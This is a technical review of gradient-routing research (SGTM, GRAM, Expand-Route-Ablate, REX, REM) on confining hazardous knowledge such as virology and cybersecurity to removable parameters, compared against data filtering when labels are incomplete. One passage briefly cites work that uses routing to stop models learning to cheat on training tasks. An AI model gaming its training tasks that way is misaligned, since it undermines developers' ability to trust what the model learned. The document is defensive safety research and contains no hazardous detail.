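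Shilov and colleagues loosened the masks to see if one training run could produce both a useful full model and a public model with little biology knowledge. They reserved 256 hidden units instead of 64 and let biology text update the embeddings and the MLP down-projections. The penalty on biology before ablation fell to 30%. After ablation it was 88%, compared with 99% for the strict version and 95% for filtering. The looser masks made the full model much more useful but left more biology in the public one.

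### GRAM makes the trade adjustable

GRAM is designed for developers who want both models. Roland and colleagues add a small auxiliary MLP to every layer for each sensitive subject, alongside the large core MLP. The layer's output is the sum of whichever modules are active:

$$h_{\text{out}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}).$$

Here $E_1$ is the core MLP, which is always on ($m_1=1$), and the others are auxiliary modules, for which $m_i$ is 1 or 0. An MLP's output is a sum over hidden units, so adding a module has the same effect as widening the layer. Roland and colleagues describe the modules as "just additional neurons". They are much like the hidden units that SGTM reserves, but each subject has its own group and no attention head is reserved. In a model with 800 million parameters, the core MLP had 6,400 hidden units per layer and each auxiliary module had 640.

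The labels determine which modules are active. A document flagged as virology passes through the core and the virology module, and the virology module always learns from it. The shared parameters, which include the core MLP, attention and embeddings, learn from it only with probability $p_{\text{as}}$ ("auxiliary spread"). At $p_{\text{as}}=0$, only the virology module learns from the document, which is SGTM's rule for flagged text.

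Text labelled as core data always updates the shared parameters. With probability $p_{\text{cr}}$ ("core robustness"), GRAM also turns on one randomly chosen auxiliary module and trains it on the same text. This prepares the shared parameters to work both with and without a module attached. SGTM, by contrast, always turns off the removable parameters for text confidently classified as harmless.

When a batch has no label, every module is active and training updates every parameter, as in SGTM. The developer doesn't need to know the text's subject, because absorption should steer learning towards the right module.

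### How much isolation costs

Roland and colleagues varied $p_{\text{as}}$ from 0 to 1 on a collection of children's stories covering 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. Each model had about 26 million parameters, all labels were correct, and $p_{\text{cr}}$ stayed at 0.5. The table gives average compute ratios over three runs. Higher is better in the first two rows and lower is better in the last two. The last row measures the removed topics again after brief fine-tuning on them.

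| | GRAM, $p_{\text{as}}=0$ | GRAM, $p_{\text{as}}=0.3$ | GRAM, $p_{\text{as}}=1$ | Data filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core topics | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Special topics, module kept | 0.88 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Special topics, module removed | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Module removed, then fine-tuned | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

Letting flagged text train the shared parameters improves core performance, but it also improves the capability that the developer is trying to remove. Raising the setting that controls this from 0 to 1 increased the core score by 0.07 and the score on removed topics by 0.20. At 0.3, GRAM scored very close to filtering in every row of the table.

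Isolation at $p_{\text{as}}=0$ scored 0.69 on removed topics, where lower is better, against 0.78 for filtering. Part of this difference is probably due to weaker general language skill, because the isolated model also did worse on the core stories (0.90 against 0.96). At the other extreme, where flagged text always updated the shared parameters, removing the module still lowered the score on removed topics from 1.04 to 0.89. A module that always takes part in predicting its topic learns some of the knowledge even when the shared parameters are free to learn it too.

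These are small models trained on simple stories, so the exact trade-off may not hold elsewhere. The experiment also used complete labels, so it doesn't show which setting is best when a classifier misses much of the text it should flag. Roland and colleagues recommend setting $p_{\text{as}}$ between 0.3 and 0.5, and they used 0.5 for virology and the other realistic subjects.

They also varied $p_{\text{cr}}$ while holding $p_{\text{as}}$ at 0.3. When core text never activated a module, the model scored 0.98 on core stories with all its modules removed but only 0.87 with one attached. For $p_{\text{cr}}$ values between 0.4 and 0.8, both scores were about 0.93. When core text always activated a module, the score with all modules removed fell to 0.79 because the shared parameters had come to depend on an attached module. SGTM's harmless stream is meant to prevent this dependence. A developer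 who plans to release only the ablated model might reasonably choose a very low $p_{\text{cr}}$, while one who wants to switch modules on and off needs an intermediate value.

Implementation details can matter as much as these settings. To train with large batches, developers often add up the gradients from several small batches before making a single update. If the small batches have different labels, this would train a module on text that should have been excluded from it. Roland and colleagues solved this by freezing the relevant modules separately for each small batch. They tested this on a model with 200 million parameters against a simpler scheme, in which all the text used for an update had the same label. The new scheme raised GRAM's compute ratio on retained subjects from 0.75 to 1.11, while the ratio on removed subjects barely changed (0.70 and 0.69). The test was a single run,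 and they have not confirmed why the difference is so large. They had used the simpler scheme in most of their larger experiments and compensated by sampling the flagged text three or four times as often.

Roland and colleagues acknowledge that running GRAM in production would make training considerably more complex. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not applied GRAM to any Claude model.

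### Models that already have the knowledge

SGTM and GRAM both require training from scratch, because they keep knowledge out of the shared parameters while the model first learns it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts the masking rule to mixture-of-experts models that have already been trained. In these models, each layer contains many small MLPs ("experts"), and a learned router sends each token to a few of them. The paper's method, REX, finds the experts that are used more for hazardous text than for general text, and copies them. In further training, hazardous text updates only the copies and general text updates only the original experts, though both update the router. After this training, the developer deletes the copies.

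In one 35-billion-parameter model, deleting the experts that REX had moved hazardous knowledge into lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions by 48.4 points and changed the score on MMLU, the general exam, by less than 3. However, because the knowledge is already spread throughout the network before REX moves it, some stays behind in the original experts and in layers that the further training leaves frozen. Jin and colleagues therefore finish with a light round of conventional unlearning. The same masking idea works on small add-on networks attached to a frozen model. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used such networks to keep models from learning to cheat on their training tasks.

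## Deleting labels on purpose in synthetic stories

Absorption is a prediction about text the classifier missed, so testing it requires knowing which text that is. Nobody knows this for a real web crawl. Two teams avoided the problem by using simple children's stories written by language models. A fixed rule decides what counts as forget data, so the researchers know every true label. They hid some of those labels, then compared gradient routing with data filtering using the same incomplete labels for both.

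### Stories about trees

Cloud and colleagues ran the earlier test, using Expand-Route-Ablate with the small model and tree stories from the previous section. About 80,000 of the 400,000 training stories were forget data. The researchers labelled a random share of these and treated the rest as retain data. When they labelled half, filtering removed 40,000 forget stories and left the other 40,000, which made up about 11% of the remaining training set. Expand-Route-Ablate trained on all 400,000 stories and routed only the 40,000 with labels.

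Each method's score was the increase in forget loss over a baseline. The baseline for filtering was a model trained on every story, while Expand-Route-Ablate was compared with its own model before ablation.

Whenever some labels were missing, Expand-Route-Ablate raised the forget loss more than filtering did. Cloud and colleagues plot the increases but don't give the numbers. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, a forum post that argues for the method, gives increases of about 0.5 for Expand-Route-Ablate and 0.3 for filtering with half of the forget stories labelled, and about 0.25 and 0.15 with a quarter labelled. A rise of 0.5 in loss cuts the typical probability of the correct next token by about 39%, and a rise of 0.3 by about 26%.

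If those figures are right, absorption was far from complete, because halving the labels halved the gain. With full absorption, the number of labels would have made almost no difference. A filter with half of the labels (0.3) also did slightly better than Expand-Route-Ablate with a quarter of them (0.25). A developer filtering with a quarter of the labels would therefore have gained more from doubling the classifier's recall than from switching to Expand-Route-Ablate.

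Two comparisons suggest that routing caused the gain. Cloud and colleagues trained a control model with the same extra units, deleted them and applied the same brief fine-tuning, but never routed any gradients. Deleting the units barely changed its loss. They also tried DEMix, the modular design that sends each kind of text through its own MLPs. Unless every forget story had a label, deleting DEMix's forget module lowered the forget loss instead of raising it. Forget stories without labels passed only through the retain module, which learned about trees from them and had far more text to learn from overall. In Expand-Route-Ablate, the new units help to predict every story, with or without a label, so they can learn some of what is in the unlabeled forget stories.

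The drawback of Expand-Route-Ablate was a higher retain loss, which grew in proportion to the amount of text it routed. Better labels therefore led to more damage to the model's performance on the text it was meant to retain. For example, after training on 1.6 million stories, one ablated model continued a harmless story about a kind girl named Lily with "they found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy," leaving out the noun after "big."

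Given an opening about a big oak tree, the Expand-Route-Ablate model produced strings of broken phrases. A model trained only on retain stories continued the same opening fluently, but turned the oak into a shiny character named Bob who goes to a store for thread. Neither model seems to have learned what an oak tree is, so some of Expand-Route-Ablate's higher forget loss probably reflects broken English rather than missing knowledge of trees.

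A preliminary measurement fits that reading. Cloud and colleagues worried that their method, Expand-Route-Ablate, might only be suppressing words like "tree", so they compared its loss with that of a model trained only on retain stories. In forget stories, Expand-Route-Ablate's loss was lower on average on the tokens they had routed and higher on the rest. So the method did more than suppress a few words, but general damage to the model could produce the same pattern.

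A commenter on the forum post concluded that developers near the frontier would probably still prefer filtering, because they care a great deal about performance and gradient routing reduces it on the retain set. In the commenter's view, the main attraction of gradient routing is that it remains feasible when labels are partial.

### How much a missed example matters

The harm from a missed example depends on how much it has in common with the others. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, studied this with image classifiers whose training data contained 1,000 corrupted images. They gave each repair method a list of between 10% and 100% of the corrupted images, and tried three kinds of corruption: random wrong labels on random images, labels swapped between two classes, and a small visual trigger that always came with the same wrong label.

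Retraining from scratch without the listed images amounts to data filtering. It failed most abruptly with the trigger, because the network learned the association from just a few unlisted images and then applied it to every image containing the trigger. A random wrong label did little harm beyond its own image.

REM starts with a trained network. It adds new neurons, unlearns the listed images from the original ones, and trains the enlarged network on the whole dataset again. All the listed images share one fixed path through the new neurons. This path comes to carry the effect of the corruption, and the aim is for unlisted corrupted images to use it too. REM then deletes the new neurons. The table gives average scores for a small convolutional network across every list length and all three kinds of corruption.

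| | Correct on corrupted images | Correct on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| Retraining without the listed images | 53.6% | 90.5% |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

REM also beat retraining in a vision transformer on a different set of images. In one run that used the trigger, with only half of the corrupted images on the list, the original network's predictions matched the false label 99% of the time at the start and about 10% at the end, which is chance with ten classes.

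Repairing a classifier differs from removing a hazardous capability, since a repaired classifier should give the right answer rather than no answer. But filtering probably has the same weakness in both cases. When many documents teach the same facts and methods, missing a few of them is more like missing a few images with the trigger than like missing a few random mislabels. Schoepf and colleagues similarly suggest that simple methods can limit word-for-word memorisation in language models, but that concepts are much harder to keep out.

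### Keeping English and removing Spanish

Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM using a language as the forget data, which is about as regular as such data can be. They had Claude 3 Haiku translate a set of English children's stories (466 million tokens) into Spanish (718 million tokens), then trained a 64-million-parameter model on both, aiming to keep English and remove Spanish. The Spanish version has more tokens because the tokenizer, built mainly for English, breaks Spanish words into more pieces.

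The experiment started with perfect labels, then moved a growing share of the Spanish stories from the flagged stream to the unlabelled one. That share is the miss rate, or 1 minus recall. The English text stayed where it was, with a quarter of it in the confirmed harmless stream. The filtered model trained for one pass on everything except the flagged Spanish stories. SGTM trained for one pass on all 1,184 million tokens at every miss rate.

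| Spanish missed | Missed Spanish (million tokens) | Text the filter trains on (million tokens) | Spanish share of that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 466 | 0% |
| 1% | 7 | 473 | 1.5% |
| 20% | 144 | 610 | 24% |
| 40% | 287 | 753 | 38% |
| 100% | 718 | 1,184 | 61% |

Before measuring either loss, Shilov and colleagues correct for the tiny probabilities that an ablated model can assign to Spanish tokens. A token with a probability of one in a million adds 13.8 to the total loss each time it appears, compared with 6.9 for a token with a probability of one in a thousand. A few extremely improbable tokens could therefore raise the loss enough to make shallow removal look thorough.

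The correction adds a constant $b_t$ to the model's output score for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. After training, Shilov and colleagues choose the constants to minimise

$$\ell_{\text{forget}}(b)+100\,\ell_{\text{retain}}(b).$$

The constants can make common Spanish tokens more likely in every context, but they don't depend on the preceding words, so they can't supply grammar or meaning. The weight of 100 keeps the correction from lowering the Spanish loss by raising the English loss. Every model, including the filtered ones, gets the same correction. A Spanish loss that stays high afterwards is better evidence that the knowledge is gone.

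With perfect labels, SGTM and filtering removed Spanish about equally well. When even a small share of the Spanish stories got past the filter, its forget loss fell quickly, as one would expect with such a regular pattern. SGTM's forget loss changed little up to a miss rate of 20%. At every miss rate above zero, it was higher than that of the filter and the older activation-masking method. The older method's forget loss also fell more slowly than the filter's.

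The ranking was different for English, where filtering had the lowest retain loss, followed by SGTM and then the older routing method. SGTM therefore did better than the older method in both languages at every miss rate, but it did better than filtering only at forgetting.

### The price at a 1% miss rate

Shilov and colleagues set the miss rate to 1% and tracked Spanish (forget) loss and English (retain) loss throughout training, so they could compare forget losses at the same retain loss. English loss falls as any of these models trains, and Spanish loss also falls to the extent that the model learns Spanish. If a model were merely undertrained, its two losses would match those of the filtered model at an earlier point in training.

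At any given English loss, SGTM had a higher Spanish loss than the filter that missed 1% of the Spanish (about 7 million tokens). By the end of training, its Spanish loss was almost the same as that of a filter that missed nothing, so SGTM nearly undid the effect of the missed tokens.

SGTM did worse on English, though, finishing with roughly the loss that the model trained with the 99% filter had reached 80% of the way through training. Even that comparison probably overstates SGTM's performance a little, because the filtered model's learning rate was still falling at the 80% mark, and a filtered model scheduled to finish there would have had a lower loss. SGTM's English loss is likely equivalent to that of a filtered model trained on somewhat less than 80% of the text.

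SGTM also processed about 2.5 times as many tokens as the 99% filter, since it trained on all the Spanish that the filter removed. Most of this extra training is due to the large share of Spanish in the corpus. If only 1% of the text were forget data, training on it would add almost no computation. SGTM's shortfall on English might shrink as well, because the harm to retain performance in the tree stories was proportional to the amount of routed text, though that result is only weak evidence because it came from the older method.

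### Varying both kinds of error

Real classifiers also flag harmless text. In another set of runs on the same stories, Shilov and colleagues varied recall and the false positive rate together. With a recall of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.1, 60% of the Spanish and 10% of the English would go to the flagged stream, and the rest to the unlabelled stream. In every run, they set aside a fixed 10% of the English as confirmed harmless text.

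Neither finished model kept what it could have learned from the wrongly flagged English text. The filter discarded that text, and SGTM confined what the model learned from it to the removable parameters.

For each combination of rates, Shilov and colleagues calculated

$$\Delta\ell=\ell_{\text{SGTM}}-\ell_{\text{filter}}$$

separately for the two languages. A positive difference on Spanish means that SGTM forgot more. A positive difference on English means that it paid more.

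On Spanish, filtering matched SGTM only when recall was perfect. SGTM did better at most other points on the grid, and its lead was largest at a recall between 0.4 and 0.8. The two extremes explain much of this. With perfect recall, the filtered training text contains no Spanish, so SGTM can't improve on filtering. With zero recall, SGTM has no flagged Spanish to specialise the removable parameters, so it becomes close to ordinary training. In between, the filtered model learns more Spanish as recall falls, while absorption at first keeps SGTM's forget loss high.

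SGTM did worse than filtering on English across most of the grid. The gap was largest when the labels had high recall and few false positives, and it shrank as the labels got worse. With good labels, the filtered model does very well because it trains on nearly all of the English text and doesn't use parameters on Spanish. With poor labels, it has to learn Spanish too, which leaves fewer parameters for English and is probably why the gap narrows.

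This pattern is unfavorable for SGTM because developers aim for high recall, and a classifier that caught only 40% to 80% of weapons-related text would be a bad one. At high recall, SGTM still causes more forgetting than filtering does, but its lead is smaller and its English penalty is near its peak.

The developer also chooses the classifier's threshold. Shilov and colleagues point out that one can compare the two methods across thresholds by drawing a classifier's ROC curve (its recall plotted against its false positive rate at every threshold) on top of the grid. That comparison uses the same threshold for both methods, but they probably need different ones. A filter needs an aggressive threshold, while SGTM could flag less because it tolerates misses better.

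For the hypothetical classifier in the opening section, the useful comparison might be between SGTM at the cautious threshold and filtering at the aggressive one. That comparison requires each method's losses at its own best threshold, but the differences on the grid show only the gap between the methods at the same point.

### Easier than real labels

One reason for caution about these results is that absorption may depend on the amount of flagged text as well as on recall. At a miss rate of 40%, SGTM still had about 431 million tokens of flagged Spanish, nearly as much as all the English in the corpus, to specialise one attention head and 64 hidden units per layer. A classifier with the same recall on a subject that makes up 1% of a corpus would supply far less flagged text relative to everything else.

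The removable parameters also need enough capacity to hold the dangerous knowledge. The forum post cautions that otherwise the model will have to store some of it in its other parameters. About 1.2 million parameters seem to have been enough for the Spanish in children's stories, but that is weak evidence of how many a large model would need for virology.

Spanish is also unusually easy to separate from English because it has so many tokens of its own, so the removable parameters can specialise in it without taking over much that the model uses for English. Hazardous virology, by contrast, shares most of its vocabulary and concepts with ordinary biology. The tree stories are a better guide to this kind of overlap because they use the same simple English as the retain stories, and ablation there left gaps in stories unrelated to trees. They are still easy to label, though, since a single keyword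 determines whether a story is forget data.

SGTM also benefited from a stream of English text that contained no Spanish, roughly 117 million tokens in the experiment that varied only the miss rate. A real classifier would put at least a few hazardous documents in that stream, and SGTM protects against those no better than filtering does. Neither experiment measured how much such a small contamination would matter. Expand-Route-Ablate had no clean stream during its main training, yet its model still forgot more than the filtered model did, which is some evidence that the advantage of gradient routing doesn't depend entirely on clean text.

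The correction for very low Spanish probabilities is a smaller concern. It requires Spanish text and correct labels, so the tested model differs slightly from the one a developer would release. But apart from the small allowance for English, the correction can only make the model appear to know more Spanish, and it applies to all the methods. Shilov and colleagues also left it out when they measured leakage, and SGTM still kept most of the missed Spanish out of the shared parameters.

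The random choice of missed stories is a bigger problem. Missed Spanish stories are just like the flagged ones, so removable parameters that have specialised in flagged Spanish can already handle them. But the same resemblance would make the missed stories easy to find. A developer could train a new classifier on the flagged Spanish and the confirmed English, run it over the unlabelled text, and catch nearly all of the missed stories. An ordinary filter would then work well. Rathi and Radford's larger token classifier similarly improved on the weak labels it learned from.

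The filter in these experiments never gets that second pass, so it is a weaker baseline than a competent developer would use. The documents a real classifier still misses after such a clean-up are those whose features it associates with harmless text. They are closer to the systematic blind spots that Ward and colleagues built into their monitors than to Spanish stories whose labels were removed at random.

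## Deleting half the labels in virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code

To be useful to a developer, absorption has to work on real technical text that makes up a tiny share of the corpus. Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on removing four subjects of this kind. They took virology from a repository of life-science papers, and cybersecurity and nuclear physics from preprints and US government research reports. The fourth subject was code in Lisp, which is rare enough to stand in for a company's private codebase. Each subject supplied about 0.25% of the training tokens. The other 99% consisted of educational web text, code in other languages and general scientific papers. The general papers were processed in the same way as the specialist ones, so a model couldn't improve on virology just by learning how papers are formatted.

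The models had 400 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens, including roughly 20 million per subject. With half the labels deleted, each GRAM module had about 10 million labelled tokens to learn its subject from, far fewer than SGTM had for Spanish.

### What happened to the unlabelled half

Roland and colleagues split the corpus into a labelled half and an unlabelled half, so label recall was 50% and there were no false positives. They compared three methods, training each with three random seeds.

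Filtering dropped the labelled forget text and treated all unlabelled text as core data, so the filtered model trained on about 10 million missed tokens per subject. The second method froze a filtered model and trained a LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights) for each subject. Removing the adapters restores the filtered model, including whatever it learned from the missed text. GRAM trained all its modules and shared parameters on the unlabelled half.

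The table gives average compute ratios after removing every module or adapter. Roland and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from each removed subject. The last column shows the result, which comes from their web page for the research.

| Half of labels missing | Core | Forget | Forget, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Data filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
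| Filtering plus adapters | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The model trained with the half-labelled filter saw only half of the forget text but reached a forget ratio of 0.85. The ordinary baseline has a ratio of about 0.5 halfway through its training, when it has also seen about half of that text. Unlike the baseline at that point, the filtered model had trained on all of the core text and finished its training schedule. The missed text, only about 0.5% of the corpus, was enough to undo most of the filtering.

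With complete labels, the filter's forget ratio would probably have been about 0.54. In a separate run of the same size that kept virology, Roland and colleagues measured 0.50 on the other three subjects. In their 800-million-parameter models, the average over all four subjects was about 0.04 higher than the average over those three. On that estimate, losing half the labels raised the filter's forget ratio by 0.31, and GRAM avoided about four fifths of the increase.

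The average may overstate GRAM's advantage, because the four subjects behave very differently. In a fully labelled GRAM model with 800 million parameters and only its virology module attached, the ratio was 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. A model learns a good deal about cybersecurity from general papers and web text but almost nothing about Lisp, so missed labels can raise the ratio far more on Lisp. If the filter's Lisp ratio rose from 0.07 to 0.85, that alone would add about 0.2 to the average, or nearly two thirds of the estimated increase. Lisp's distinctive syntax makes it more like Spanish than like hazardous virology. GRAM's advantage on virology alone could be much smaller than 0.25.

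### Missing knowledge or a damaged model

As with the tree stories, part of GRAM's high forget loss could come from ablation damage. Fine-tuning should repair such damage quickly, and it did shrink GRAM's lead over filtering from 0.25 to 0.09.

However, the increase from 0.60 to 0.76 is about what one would expect from a model that had never seen the text. A model of the same size whose data was filtered with complete labels went from 0.50 to 0.66 in the same test, and it had no modules to remove. The model filtered with half the labels probably gained nothing because it had already trained on about 20 times as much text from each subject as the fine-tuning supplied.

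GRAM's core ratio of 0.96 is also hard to reconcile with general damage. Roland and colleagues also looked at the loss on individual tokens, using models trained with full labels and a few sentences chosen as illustrations. In a sentence about herpes virus latency, removing the virology module raised the loss on words such as "latency" and "viral" and left it almost unchanged on ordinary words. So most of GRAM's higher forget loss seems to come from missing knowledge, although someone with a little relevant text can recover part of that knowledge.

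### What GRAM needed to get this result

The core ratios of GRAM and the half-labelled filter differ by 0.03, and their 90% confidence intervals overlap, so the loss of general capability was small and may have been zero. Oddly, filtering with complete labels had the lowest core ratio, at 0.92. Roland and colleagues think the specialist text probably helps the model with core text. That may be part of the reason, but 0.5% of the corpus is very little text to produce such a gain. Implementation details can have effects of similar size. In a single 200-million-parameter run, changing how an ordinary model accumulated gradients moved its core ratio from 0.95 to 1.00.

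GRAM also needed a different architecture for the half-label test. With complete labels, Roland and colleagues made the core MLP as wide as an ordinary model's, and each module added another 10%. For the half-label test, they cut the core to 95% of the ordinary width and each module to 1.25%, which reduced each module from 512 hidden units per layer to about 61. They found this change necessary for good performance but don't explain why.

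A likely reason is that every module trains on the unlabelled text, nearly all of which is core data. The unlabelled text has about 4 billion tokens, while each module's own subject has 10 million labelled tokens, which GRAM sampled three or four times as often as usual. Large modules would probably have learned a lot of general language from the unlabelled text, and the model would have lost it when the modules were removed. A developer might therefore have to choose the module size based on how much of the corpus is labelled. Roland and colleagues tested only one level of missing labels, so it isn't clear how the best size changes with recall, or how large GRAM's advantage would be at a recall of 95%.

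As in the Spanish experiment, the filtering did not include a second pass with a classifier trained on the labelled text. Such a classifier could probably have found most of the unlabelled virology papers and Lisp files.

The experiment also doesn't show that each subject went into its own module. Roland and colleagues write that modules unrelated to the unlabelled text learned far less from it than the relevant module did. But in the reported test they removed all four modules at once, so the score would have been the same if half of the virology had ended up in the cybersecurity module. Where the virology ended up makes no difference to a developer who wants all four subjects gone, but it matters a great deal to one who wants to give a virologist only the virology module.

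### Complete labels, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters

With complete labels, GRAM removes knowledge about as well as filtering does. Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes with each method, using more training text for larger models and keeping the four subjects at 1% of the core data. The table gives compute ratios for models that kept virology, so "forget" is the average over the other three subjects. Results for the two largest sizes come from single runs.

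| Parameters | Core, filtering | Core, GRAM | Forget, filtering | Forget, GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 100 million | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 200 million | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 400 million | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 800 million | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 2 billion | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 5 billion | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

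GRAM did slightly worse on core text than filtering at every model size. It was also slightly worse at removal in the smaller models, but the difference disappeared by 800 million parameters. Adapters on a filtered model did about as well as either.

As with filtered medical text, the falling forget ratios mean that larger models fall further behind an unfiltered model of the same size, not that they know less about the removed subjects than smaller models do. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models improve on any subject mostly by gaining general language skill, which core text also teaches, while large models' improvement depends more on text about the subject itself.

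GRAM's ratio on the virology it kept was between 0.94 and 1.02 for models of up to 2 billion parameters. The ratio rose to 1.51 at 5 billion, but this is an artefact: at that size, Roland and colleagues switched to their improved gradient accumulation but kept the oversampling that had compensated for the old scheme.

### Many models from one training run

When the labels are complete, GRAM has no advantage in containing the knowledge, but a developer can still get 16 different models from a single training run by turning each of its four modules on or off.

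With only the virology module on, the 800-million-parameter model scored 0.99 on virology and 0.96 on core text. Turning on all four modules, a combination not used in training, lowered these scores to 0.95 and 0.90. Roland and colleagues say the capabilities combine cleanly, which is fair for virology but overlooks the loss on core text. Adapters combined much worse, with virology falling from 0.95 to 0.78 and core text from 0.95 to 0.76 when all four were on.

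GRAM also worked with more topics. On the children's stories, Roland and colleagues raised the number of topics with their own modules from 4 to 20 while holding their combined share of the text at 20%. Core performance stayed at about 0.88 and retained topics at about 0.9. Forget ratios rose modestly, within a range of 0.65 to 0.74, probably because each module had less text to learn from. A module can also run at partial strength. As they increased its weight from 0 to 1, performance on its topic rose steadily and core performance barely changed.

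The test with half the labels deleted covered only the model with every module removed, so nobody has yet shown that GRAM can offer this choice of models when many labels are missing.

As of July 2026, no production model used GRAM, and Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* left open whether any would. A developer could also delete the modules before publishing an open-weight model. AE Studio, where most of the researchers work, said in its newsletter *GRAM momentum edition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pointed to the research as one promising way to make open-weight models safer.

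### Removable experts need labels once

REX, the October 2026 method that moves hazardous knowledge into removable experts, starts from a finished mixture-of-experts model and needs far less labelled text than pretraining would. Jin and colleagues used at most 164 million tokens of hazardous biology text and about 7 million of cybersecurity text, along with some general web text. They labelled whole collections, so everything in the biology collection counts as hazardous and everything in the web collection as general.

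This first stage does not protect against missed labels. REX switches off the removable experts for general text, so a hazardous page in the general collection would train only experts that stay in the released model. Unlike GRAM and SGTM, REX has no separate stream for uncertain text. Jin and colleagues did not test REX with missing or wrong labels.

Later fine-tuning needs no labels. The developer reattaches the removable experts, fine-tunes the whole model on ordinary instruction data, and deletes the experts again before release. If the experts absorb hazardous knowledge during this stage, the released model should regain less of it than a model fine-tuned without them.

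Jin and colleagues tested this with WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Guessing would score 25%. The table shows accuracy on its biology questions for three open-weight models. "Cleanup" is a light round of RMU, an unlearning technique that scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text.

| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
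| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Experts deleted, no cleanup | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Cleanup only | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| Experts deleted, then cleanup | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Same model, fine-tuned without the experts | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Same model, fine-tuned with the experts, which are then deleted | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

The 48.4-point drop described earlier for Qwen3.5 is the difference between two models that had both been through cleanup, one with the removable experts and one without. Before cleanup, deleting those experts lowered the score by only 18.9 points. Still, the removable experts did hold something specific, since accuracy in Intern-S2 was 64.3% after Jin and colleagues deleted them, compared with about 79% after the same number of original experts were deleted at random.

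Keeping the experts attached during fine-tuning reduced the rebound in biology scores after 250 million tokens by about two thirds in Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, and by about a quarter in Intern-S2. On the cybersecurity questions, where the original models scored between 51% and 59%, the released models finished between 27% and 34%, compared with about 36% for the models fine-tuned without the experts. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to the router, which sends hazardous text mainly to the removable experts, so that updates from such text collect there. After the first stage, those experts received 65% to 76% of the routing weight on biology text from the hazardous collection, and at most about 20% on general text.

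But the experiment doesn't show that the experts absorb new hazardous text. Jin and colleagues had removed the life-science material from the fine-tuning data, so the models probably weren't learning much new biology. The scores more likely rose because fine-tuning undid the cleanup and exposed knowledge that was still in the network. Attached experts could prevent some of that without absorbing anything. If the model can already use them to predict biology text, fine-tuning has less error to correct by restoring that knowledge in the other parameters. Adding a known quantity of hazardous documents to the fine-tuning data would distinguish the two explanations.

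REX also removed a lot of legitimate biology knowledge. Deleting the experts and applying cleanup lowered scores on MMLU, the general exam, by 4 to 6 points compared with the original models. Scores on its ten biology and health subjects fell by 20 to 22 points, while the other subjects lost less than 3. At least in Intern-S2, most of the biology and health drop came from moving and deleting the experts. The model still scored 85.8% on those subjects when Jin and colleagues applied cleanup alone, but only 68.2% after all three steps.

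## Why missed text is learned mostly in the removable parameters

The experiments that deleted labels show that gradient routing keeps more of the unwanted subject out of the finished model than filtering does. But they measure only the finished model, so they don't directly test absorption, which is a claim about what happens during training.

According to Cloud and colleagues, who proposed the idea, training on flagged text creates features in the removable parameters that are useful on a wider range of text than the classifier flagged. So in their account, these features are also active when the model processes related text that the classifier missed, and they make its predictions there more accurate. The smaller error then leaves the shared parameters with less to learn, because a network learns from its errors.

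### A model with two parameters

A toy model shows the effect. It has one fact to learn, that the correct output is 1. Its prediction is $r+f$, where $r$ stands for the shared parameters and $f$ for the removable ones, and both start at 0. The loss is half the squared error and the step size is 0.1, so each example adds $0.1e$ to whichever of $r$ and $f$ it is allowed to update, where $e=1-r-f$ is the current error. A flagged example updates only $f$ and shrinks the error by 10%, while a missed example updates both and shrinks it by 20%.

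The table follows the model as flagged and missed examples alternate.

| Example | $r$ | $f$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Flagged | 0 | 0.100 | 0.900 |
| Missed | 0.090 | 0.190 | 0.720 |
| Flagged | 0.090 | 0.262 | 0.648 |
| Missed | 0.155 | 0.327 | 0.518 |
| After many more | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0 |

If $k$ flagged examples come before each missed one, the final value of the shared parameter is

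$$r_\infty=\frac{0.1\times 0.9^{k}}{1-0.8\times 0.9^{k}}.$$

With $k=1$ this gives 0.32, so deleting $f$ leaves the model with about a third of the fact. With four flagged examples for each missed one, $r$ ends near 0.14, because $f$ has already removed much of the error before the model trains on a missed example.

A filtered model has no $f$ and never trains on the flagged examples. It trains $r$ alone on the missed ones, and $r$ tends to 1. $r$ reaches 0.65 after ten missed examples and 0.99 after 44. A better classifier delays this, but the filtered model still learns the whole fact if the classifier misses enough examples.

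If the model trains on 20 flagged examples before any missed ones, the error will already have fallen to 0.12, so $r$ can never rise above about 0.06.

This argument assumes that $f$ is active when the model processes missed text. If $f$ were switched off for those examples, their error would be $1-r$ whatever $f$ had learned, and $r$ would again tend to 1. Cloud and colleagues say this is why absorption fails in DEMix, where each kind of text passes only through its own module. A feature in one module can't stop another module from learning the same feature if the two never process the same text.

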